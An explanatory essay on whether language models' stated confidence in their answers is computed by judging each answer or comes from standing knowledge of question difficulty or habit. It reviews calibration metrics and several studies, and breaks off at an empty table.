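# Whether language models' reports of their own uncertainty are computed for each answer or reflect standing capacities

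## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When a user asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct, it usually gives a number or a phrase, which researchers call its verbal confidence. People who build on these models use verbal confidence partly because they lack a better measure, since most commercial models do not expose the probabilities they compute internally.

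Suppose a user asks a language model, "What is the name for a hare's nest?" The model correctly answers "form". The user then asks how sure it is, and it replies "80% sure". The question about the hare's nest comes from the experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026).

The model could have arrived at 80% in several ways. It may have judged the specific answer "form" against what it has learned about hares. It may instead have learned that answers to questions about rare animal vocabulary are wrong about one time in five, in which case it would also have given 80% for "burrow". Or it may give roughly 80% after any answer. The reply would be identical in each case, so a single exchange isn't enough to tell which one happened.

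### How a model processes and stores text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model therefore runs once for each token in an answer.

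When a language model runs, it converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the open Google model on which Kumaran and colleagues did most of their work, has 62 layers. At every position in the text, each layer uses an attention step to bring in information from other positions and a feed-forward step to transform what is already at that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that each step adds its result to the numbers already in the list. The resulting numbers at each position and layer are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model turns the last position's activations into probabilities for the next token.

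Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets them, and afterward they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations exist only for the text the model is processing.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. Attention is restricted this way because the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, and access to later tokens would reveal the token it has to predict.

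The activations over the word "hare" are therefore the same whether the user stops there or goes on for a page. Later tokens can use the work done at an earlier position without repeating it. For example, a position at layer 30 can draw on whatever an earlier position had worked out by layer 29. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), activations are the only channel between the model's layers and positions. If the model makes a judgement of "form" at one point in the text and that judgement affects a number several tokens later, the judgement has to travel through the activations, unless the model has written it out in words.

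Now put a line break after "form", and after the line break the request for a confidence rating. The activations at the line break can depend on the question and on the answer. They cannot depend on the request, which comes later. Any assessment of the answer that exists at that position is one the model made without being asked, and Kumaran and colleagues report that confidence is in fact already there. (The argument needs the request to come last. An instruction at the top of the prompt to rate every answer would be visible to everything below it.)

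Two accounts differ on when a model computes its confidence. In on-request computation, which papers call "just-in-time", the model computes its confidence only when asked for it. In answer-time computation, or "cached retrieval", the model computes its confidence as it completes the answer, stores it in the activations, and reads it out later.

### Four measures of confidence

The oldest measure needs no question about confidence at all. A token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token as it produced it. For an answer of several tokens researchers usually take the average,

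$$\text{average log-probability} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the probabilities the model gave them, each in light of the prompt and the answer tokens before it. If the model gave its two answer tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the logarithms are about −0.11 and −0.69 and the average is −0.40. Averaging keeps a long answer from looking doubtful merely because it is long.

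This measures confidence in a particular wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both name the same man, but even a model that is certain of the answer will split its probability between the two phrasings.

Eliciting verbal confidence avoids the problem of wording by asking the model directly how confident it is in its answer. The main prompt of Kumaran and colleagues shows the model a question with the answer it gave earlier, tells it not to reason, and offers ten classes from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other versions ask for a whole number up to 100 or a single digit. The model produces the rating the same way it produces any other text. It outputs "80" because that token was probable given the preceding text, and nothing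 in the mechanism guarantees that the number refers to a state of the model.

The remaining two measures come from Kadavath and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52 billion weights. Their definitions are still used, although the models are long obsolete.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The researchers showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability it gave to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities stayed near 50% and were not very informative, but with twenty examples they became reasonably accurate. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when answers were short.

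A language model usually has no explicit way to tell the tokens it wrote from tokens that somebody else supplied. Kumaran and colleagues note in a footnote to the same paper that if someone pastes the model's answer back in after the same preceding text, the activations are the same as when the model wrote it. Mechanically, then, a model that evaluates "its own answer" in this setting is evaluating some text in its context.

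P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without an answer in the input. To train the model to produce this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each question 30 times, sampling each answer from the model's own probabilities. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output to the model for the estimate and trained it together with the whole model.

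Those 30 attempts show the difference between P(True) and P(IK). An ideal P(IK) for that question is 20/30, or 67%, for every attempt. An ideal P(True) is near 100% for each of the 20 right attempts and near zero for each of the other 10. P(IK) carries question-level information, meaning what one can predict about correctness from the question alone. P(True) can also carry answer-level information, which depends on the answer the model gave. It doesn't have to, because a model could ignore the proposed answer and output a P(True) based only on the difficulty of the question.

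### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A confidence measure can be good in two separate ways, and researchers score them separately.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

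$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

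Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in it, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For each bin, acc is the share of right answers and conf is the mean confidence. For example, a model might answer ten trivia questions and state only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

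Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Zero would be perfect.

The other virtue is distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

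A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the same model lowered every report by 50 percentage points, to 40% and 10%, its ECE would rise to 0.35, but its AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change. If it instead stated 60% for all ten answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical reports carry no information about which answers to trust.

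Real models fall somewhere in between. Gemma 3 27B answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly, and Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for its verbal confidence. Its average token log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75. A program that printed "77.4%" after every answer would have had a lower ECE than Gemma, so good calibration alone is no evidence that a model evaluates anything.

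An AUROC of 0.71 is better evidence, since a constant figure can only score 0.5, but it does not establish that the model assessed its answers. If the five answers at 90% in the example were all to easy questions and the five at 60% all to hard ones, the model could have reached 0.71 from the questions alone. P(IK) shows that this is possible, because it is computed without an answer and still reaches a high AUROC. On trivia questions it had not trained on, the 52-billion-weight model of Kadavath and colleagues separated the questions it mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. The model had been trained for exactly this task, so the result shows how much can be predicted from the question, but not how much of that information an ordinary verbal report uses.

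The same paper raises the possibility that the model may have learned how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. To test this, the researchers compared P(IK) in two models of the same design, A and B, that had trained on different text. On the 650 test questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right.

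They then trained both models to predict which questions A could answer. If a model had privileged access to its own knowledge, meaning information that an outside observer lacks, A should have predicted its own successes better than B did. A scored 0.8633 and B scored 0.8631. When the task was to predict B's successes, B did better, scoring 0.8717 to A's 0.8460. The researchers call the result mixed, which seems fair. The scores probably largely reflected which questions were hard for both models.

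ECE and AUROC also have known defects. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, explains that ECE mixes up a model's overall confidence with how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task itself. The survey also reports that when researchers asked several leading models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, over 75% of the replies fell on just three values. This looks like habit, though a model could still choose among the three values according to the answer.

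### What "fresh" and "standing" can mean

Someone who knows how to multiply still knows how while asleep. When she multiplies 17 by 6 and gets 102, she uses that existing capacity to do a new calculation. It would be odd to ask whether the answer came from the capacity or the calculation, because it came from both.

If she is then asked how sure she is of the 102, she might redo the multiplication. She might say "95%" because she recalls that she seldom gets products this small wrong. Or she might say "pretty sure" because she always says that. Each reply draws on something she already had, and each takes a moment's thought. But if she had written 112 by mistake, redoing the multiplication would have lowered her confidence, while the other two replies would have stayed the same.

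A report can be "fresh" in a weak or a strong sense. It is fresh in the weak sense if the model computed something to produce it. This is trivially true of every output of a language model, even a habitual "80%", because the model runs its layers to produce each token. The sense worth debating is the strong one, which requires that the model evaluated this particular answer, so that a different answer to the same question could have led to a different number.

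"Standing" is a broader term. It may refer to standing knowledge, which is information stored in the weights before the question arrives, such as which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. It may refer to a default level, the confidence a model habitually states whatever the question or answer. It may also refer to a general ability, a learned procedure for evaluating answers that stays the same from question to question but runs anew on each. All three are stored in the weights, but they differ in what the model has to do when it produces a report.

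| Where the number comes from, if from one source only | What is there beforehand | What happens for this report | Does the model evaluate this answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing knowledge | Information about which questions tend to go wrong | The model places the question among easier and harder ones | No |
| Default level | A habit of stating, say, 80% | The model outputs its usual figure | No |
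| General ability | A procedure for judging answers | The procedure runs on the answer | Yes |

The strong sense of "fresh" therefore conflicts with the first two rows and fits the third. If one person says confidence is "computed each time", meaning that the model judges each answer, and another calls it "a standing capacity", meaning that the model does so by a fixed procedure, they could both be right. How general such a procedure might be is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues know of no work on whether models assess themselves with a single mechanism across all subjects or a different one for each.

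Psychologists make a related distinction for people. Metacognitive knowledge is what a person knows about her own abilities, while metacognitive experience covers states that arise during a task, such as a feeling of knowing or of confidence. These correspond loosely to the table's first and last rows, respectively. The distinction does not cover habit, which is a serious candidate for explaining language models' reports of uncertainty.

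The conflicts arise only if someone claims that one source accounts for the whole number. A model could start from a habitual 90%, drop to 80% because the question concerns obscure vocabulary, and drop further because "burrow" fits hares badly. Evaluating an answer also uses another kind of standing knowledge, facts about the subject, since a model can hardly judge the answer "form" without some information about hares in its weights. The conflict is with the view that the number depends only on information about difficulty and not on the answer.

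A model can compute a report of its uncertainty for the occasion without evaluating an answer. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK) score, the estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%. When they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%. The weights were the same both times, and a table of question difficulties fixed in advance could not have produced the change, so the model must have computed the score from the text it was given. It had no answer to evaluate, so the report was sensitive to the situation but still only about the question.

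When a model forms its confidence is a separate matter from what it bases that confidence on, and evidence about one does not settle the other. In cached retrieval, the model retrieves an assessment that it made while processing the current question and answer and held in its activations. The name can mislead because it suggests that the confidence existed beforehand, as in a standing-knowledge account. If the assessment concerned the answer, the report is fresh in the strong sense even when the model prints it a hundred tokens later. By contrast, a model that starts computing its confidence only when the user asks might assess only the difficulty of the question.

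## The view that confidence is computed for each answer

On this view, a model that replies "80% sure" has evaluated its answer, "form", and would have evaluated "burrow" if it had given that answer instead. One argument for this is that at every position after the answer, the model's layers can draw on the question, the answer and whatever the weights hold about hares, so they can check whether the answer fits without a special mechanism. Language models also do similar work without being asked. Kumaran and colleagues cite experiments on factual recall in which models gathered many attributes of a subject at the last token of its name, and only later selected the one the text called for.

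This shows only that a model could evaluate each answer. People who think models actually do so disagree about when the evaluation happens and which signal it uses.

### What on-request and answer-time computation predict

If a model computes its confidence only when asked, the activations just after its answer hold information about the question and the answer, as they would for any text, but no assessment of confidence. The model might even solve the problem again when it reaches the request. If it computes its confidence when it answers, those activations already hold that assessment.

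On both accounts, the last token of the request can influence the rating, because the model produces the rating there. They differ over the post-answer position, the first token after the answer.

| Intervention | On-request computation predicts | Answer-time computation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Push the activations at the post-answer position toward those of high-confidence answers | No change in the rating | A higher rating |
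| Do the same at the last token of the request | A higher rating | A higher rating, with the effect peaking in later layers than at the post-answer position |
| Stop the last token of the request from attending to the question and answer | A disrupted rating | Little change |

The interventions of Kumaran and colleagues mostly gave the results expected if a model computes its confidence when it answers, though they regard this as the main route rather than the only one. In any case, the model can put any stored assessment into the right format only after the user asks for a confidence report, since the user may want a percentage, a single digit or a phrase.

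### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, express the main positions as mathematical models of a simple experiment. A person watches a display that moves left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$) and presses a button to report the direction she sees. Her internal reading of the evidence, $X_{\text{act}}$, is the true direction plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. She presses "right" if the reading is above zero and "left" otherwise.

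In a first-order model, the same reading also determines her confidence. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid X_{\text{act}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X_{\text{act}}/\sigma^2}}.$$

This is above one half exactly when $X_{\text{act}}$ is above zero, which is also exactly when she presses "right". Her confidence in whichever button she pressed is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}},$$

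and this can never fall below 50%. With $\sigma = 1$, a reading of −0.5 makes her press "left" with 73% confidence, and a reading of −0.05 makes her press "left" with 52% confidence. No reading can make her press "left" and then believe that "right" was the better choice, because any such reading would have made her press "right".

People do notice their own mistakes, often very quickly, so Fleming and Daw consider two ways around this limit. In their postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice. Suppose the person presses "left" after a reading of −0.5, and then a second, equally reliable reading of +1.5 arrives. The two sum to +1, so the probability of "right" is 88% and her confidence in "left" is 12%. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) also conclude that confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision.

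In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person has two readings, one that drives her choice and one that she uses to rate it. The readings may be correlated, but when she rates her choice she sees only the second reading and the button she pressed. She uses these to work out how likely her choice was to be correct. Fleming and Daw point out that she would use the same computation to rate somebody else's choice.

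Suppose the two readings have independent noise and each alone would point to the correct button 84% of the time. She presses "left", but her second reading is +1, which alone would make "right" 88% likely. Her press is also evidence, since she presses the correct button 84% of the time. Together they make "right" 58% likely, so her confidence in "left" is only 42% and she has detected a probable error. If the second reading had been neutral, she would have been 84% confident in her press because of her usual accuracy. (In a simulation that Fleming and Daw ran with different settings, this figure was about 70%.) A second-order report can therefore be computed for each answer and still depend partly on standing knowledge, in this case her estimate of her own average accuracy.

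If the act of choosing is itself evidence about whether the choice is right, people should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before. Fleming and Daw compare their simulations with an experiment in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram. People who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones than people who rated it first.

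In Kumaran and colleagues' version of the first-order account for language models, verbal confidence is a readout of token log-probabilities, the same signal that selected the answer. In their version of the second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

The proof about the two buttons needs some adjustment for language models, because they choose among many possible answers. If a model always gives its top answer, and it assigns a probability of 40% to "form", 35% to "burrow" and 25% to "nest", a first-order readout would be 40%. The model could then correctly report that "form" is more likely wrong than right, but it could not report that "burrow" is a better answer.

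Language models don't quite meet that condition. Software often draws tokens at random, so a model may output an answer to which it assigned a lower probability than another. Even a model that always takes the most probable token can produce an answer that is not the most probable overall. For example, if the most probable first token has a probability of 0.6 and its most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3. An answer that starts with a token at 0.4 and has a certain continuation would have a probability of 0.4. Self-correction is therefore evidence for a second-order process only if researchers have excluded these cases.

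### The signal that chooses the answer

The best evidence that language models have a usable first-order signal comes from *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), which studies logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. When a model must choose between answers A and B, the difference between the two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the answers' probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. The sign of the difference shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly.

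The researchers asked whether this difference behaves like statistical decision confidence, a standard from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the chooser's internal evidence. That evidence is

$$d = \Delta + \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence in the stimulus and $\epsilon$ is noise. The sign of $d$ determines the choice and its size determines the confidence, as in the first-order model above.

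This predicts that as the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct answers and fall on wrong ones. When the evidence for "right" is strong, only unusually large noise can push $d$ below zero, and usually only just below. The figures below follow from the equation when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength of evidence $\Delta$ | Share of wrong choices | Average size of $d$ when right | Average size of $d$ when wrong |
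|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On a graph, the lines for right and wrong answers start together and spread apart, a shape the researchers call a folded X.

The researchers gave models pictures and asked which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. A language model computes the same logits each time it gets the same picture, so they created the noise by varying irrelevant details such as a circle's exact position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the logit difference showed the folded X on all three tasks. It also predicted which answers were right among pictures of equal nominal difficulty.

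Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's line for wrong answers on the contrast task was flat. The folded X also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had more people, even though Qwen got only 61.8% of these right. It did not appear when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes of objects. The logit difference still helped predict correctness there, but on wrong answers it stayed level or rose as the pictures became clearer. The researchers think this result is inconclusive, because nobody knows how blur maps onto the evidence the model uses.

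The researchers read the logits directly and never asked a model for a number, so none of these results concern stated confidence. The folded X also could not be used to determine which kind of process produces stated confidence, since Fleming and Daw show that their first-order, postdecisional and second-order models all produce that pattern.

In a further test, the researchers showed Qwen its earlier answers on the contrast task and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen ranked its answers well. Those it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers, and its choices closely matched the logit difference. But it was far off about how likely its answers were to be right. It withheld 87.7% of them, and those were right 91.2% of the time, so under the 60% rule it should have kept most of them.

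### What stated confidence adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's verbal confidence. Activations at the position after the answer explained a further 38%. If verbal confidence were a first-order readout, the log-probabilities should have explained most of the variance. Intervening at the last position before the answer, where the model computes the first answer token, did not change the confidence rating. The researchers conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

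The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Information missing from the log-probabilities could concern the answer, but it could also concern the question's difficulty or style of wording. And the position before the answer relates only to the answer's first token, while most answers were a few tokens long.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises a more serious difficulty. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a later step, they decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that log-probabilities could predict. What remained predicted whether the model would give its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and question set. It was no better than guessing at predicting whether the answer was correct,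 with a median AUROC of 0.49.

In these tests, verbal confidence added no information about correctness beyond what token probabilities already gave. It did add something else, which Kumaran describes as a readiness to commit to the answer. This is hard to square with the idea that the model takes a second, better-informed look at its answer, but it doesn't rule out a biased second look. People often become more confident in an option because they chose it, and Kumaran and colleagues note that language models show a similar bias. Verbal confidence was still linked to commitment after Kumaran controlled for the difficulty of the question, which is some evidence that the ratings depended on more than the question. His test may put verbal confidence at a disadvantage, though, because the probability of a single answer letter is an unusually clean signal, whereas the probability of a free-text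 answer is spread over many wordings.

### Confidence worked out in writing

A model can also evaluate an answer in its visible reasoning, the text that many recent models write before they answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that reliable confidence comes from this reasoning. On their account, a model has no reliable belief about its own uncertainty until it has explored the possible answers in writing. They contrast this with the view that the model already has a hidden belief about its uncertainty and reads it out.

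One study tested DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 270 questions, about half of them factual and half mathematical. The researchers controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped early. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80, but accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, so the set of questions the model got wrong had changed too.

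The factual questions give a cleaner comparison because about 200 tokens of reasoning moved accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. This was close to the 0.89 of semantic entropy, which samples many answers to a question (ten here), groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers it found and estimated which one DeepSeek would give. They used the spread of these estimates as an uncertainty score. When the second model read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. They infer that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of uncertainty and that its stated confidence may only summarise the alternatives in its reasoning.

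Their first inference is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is well above chance. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, got 0.69 from the same model without reasoning on a larger set of trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.71 when instructed not to reason. These models had some information about their likely errors before they wrote anything.

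However, written reasoning does affect a model's stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues removed parts of DeepSeek's reasoning on the trivia questions, gave the model the rest, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating.

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
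| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the first four rows, so the changes in confidence came from the text. Removing the passage in which the model explicitly discussed its confidence did little harm, but removing the alternatives it had considered did much more, which supports Podolak and Verma's idea that the alternatives matter. Removing the model's hedges made it overconfident, although its ratings separated right from wrong answers better than before.

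### Whether other reasoning models behave the same way

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not produce long reasoning. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, but adding "Wait" to completed reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further. The largest gains Podolak and Verma found came from the first few hundred tokens, so the two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes early.

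Kumaran tested more recent reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B, but did not vary the length of their reasoning as Podolak and Verma had. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Even in reasoning models, the ratings were not pure estimates of correctness.

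Token probabilities, on the other hand, lost much of their advantage. Kumaran could compare the two measures in seven cases with reasoning models, and stated confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers in four of them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, suggests that this happens because once the reasoning has settled on an answer, that answer becomes a very probable continuation whether or not it is correct. When the researchers had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, its token probabilities approached certainty after a single round, but its accuracy did not improve.

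Internal signals remain relevant when models reason. In Magistral Small, another reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues still found confidence represented at the post-answer position, with further traces across the written reasoning.

### Self-evaluation or a summary of the text

The second model in Podolak and Verma's experiment was about as good as DeepSeek at spotting DeepSeek's errors, but the rank correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.57, so the two orderings shared only about a third of their variation. The rest could be noise, or could include information that DeepSeek had but did not write down. The abstract of the version Podolak and Verma published at a workshop in November 2025 no longer mentions the second model.

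The experiment also cannot show whether the reasoning created DeepSeek's confidence or expressed it. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In the printed example, it writes that it is "pretty confident" before it gives its final rating. A reader could notice such a remark even if the remark came from an internal assessment.

If DeepSeek's number only summarizes text that anyone could read, it would not show that DeepSeek has privileged access to its uncertainty. But DeepSeek could still have evaluated its answer. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person rates her own choice by the same method she would use for a stranger's, and she computes a new rating for each choice.

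The strong sense of "fresh" requires the summary to take account of the answer given, and the second model's score did not. Podolak and Verma give the example of where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born. DeepSeek's reasoning shifts between Cambridge and London, and the second model gives Cambridge a 90% chance of being DeepSeek's answer and London 10%. The spread of those estimates is 0.47 bits, whichever city DeepSeek then named. A score of this kind still reached an AUROC of 0.841. DeepSeek could therefore have produced ratings about as good as its own from how much its reasoning shifted between answers, without judging its final answer.

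## The view that reports express standing knowledge of what is hard

On the standing-knowledge view, a model that rates its answer "form" at 80% bases the rating mostly on the kind of question and does not examine how it reached the answer. It would have given "burrow" about the same rating.

The view is attractive partly because the question alone is a good predictor of whether a model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict which questions Meta's Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using no information from inside the model. They gave each question to sBERT, a small program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a classifier on the output. sBERT has 22.7 million weights to Llama's 8 billion, so it can hold few of the facts needed to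 answer the questions. The classifier still predicted Llama's successes with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. Gemma 3 27B's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, which is within this range, though the models and questions differ.

The classifier could use a question's topic, since Llama might be strong in science and weak in history. It could also use the question's format, since a guess between two options is right half the time and a guess at an open question almost never is. It could even learn which topics tend to have marking errors. For example, one question set accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field and marks other correct answers wrong.

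To see how much the subject mattered, the researchers trained the sBERT classifier on some subjects in a question set called ParaRel and tested it on others. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, so most of its ability to predict whether Llama would answer correctly on this set came from the subject of the question. They also trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, on Llama's activations at the point where it begins its answer. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Its lead over the sBERT classifier roughly doubled on the new subjects, so Llama's activations contained predictive information that sBERT's did not.

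Information about Llama may not account for all of that lead. A question about an obscure painter is hard for nearly every model, but sBERT may lack the information that the painter is obscure. A better outside predictor would have roughly as much knowledge as the model whose success it predicts.

### Predicting one's own answers and another model's

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used large language models as the outside observers. They first recorded which questions Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B got right and wrong on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The two models wrote their answers out, often in a paragraph, and another model with access to the correct answers marked them.

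They then fine-tuned both models on each record, training them further to say "yes" or "no" to whether a named model would answer a question correctly. In one version the prompt contained the question and the model's name, and in the other it also contained the model's answer. They used the probability of "yes" as the prediction. The two versions are trained forms of P(IK) and P(True), extended so that one model can make predictions about another. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and tested it on about 3,500 others.

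| Predictor | Whose answers it predicts | Accuracy from the question alone | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama's | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Qwen's | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |

From the question alone, Qwen predicted Llama's successes about as well as Llama did. Their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%, but always predicting "yes" would have done as well, since Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly. The AUROCs are more informative, and they show that both predictors had learned something about which questions Llama gets wrong, to about the same degree.

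Qwen predicted its own successes better than Llama predicted them, by 0.031 AUROC. But Qwen also predicted Llama's successes slightly better than Llama did, so some of that lead probably reflects Qwen being a better predictor in general. One way to allow for this is to compare the average AUROC of the two self-predictions with that of the two cross-predictions. The self-prediction average is higher by 0.013 for this pair, and by 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. These differences are too small to mean much, since Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B's prediction of its own successes, from separate comparisons, that differ by 0.011.

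When shown Llama's answers, Qwen was much better at judging them than Llama was. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly. Knowing the subject helped more than having written the answer.

This last result only partly supports the standing-knowledge view. It suggests that a model has little special insight into its own answers, but it also shows that Qwen was evaluating answers, because its AUROC for Llama rose from 0.753 to 0.875 when it could see what Llama had written. A predictor that relied only on the difficulty of the question would not have improved.

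### One predictor for eight models

If models find the same things hard, one model's record should help predict another's. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models from three families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. They compared it with eight other copies, each fine-tuned on the record of only one of these models.

The eight-model predictor had a higher AUROC than the single-model predictors for all eight models, with an average of 0.866 against 0.825. It even predicted Qwen3 8B's successes better than the copy of Qwen3 8B trained only to predict its own, at 0.867 against 0.835. On trivia questions, the averages were 0.901 and 0.869. The researchers also trained a similar predictor on six models' records from a database-query writing task, and it did better than single-model predictors for the two models they used for the comparison.

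Part of this advantage came from extra training. The researchers gave the eight-model predictor as much training as the eight single-model predictors combined, so it learned from about eight times as many marked answers as any one of them. When they trained both kinds until more training stopped helping, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The remaining gap is still evidence that other models' mistakes carry information about Llama's.

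The researchers also varied how much of each answer the predictors could see. These are the AUROCs for predicting Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record only | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
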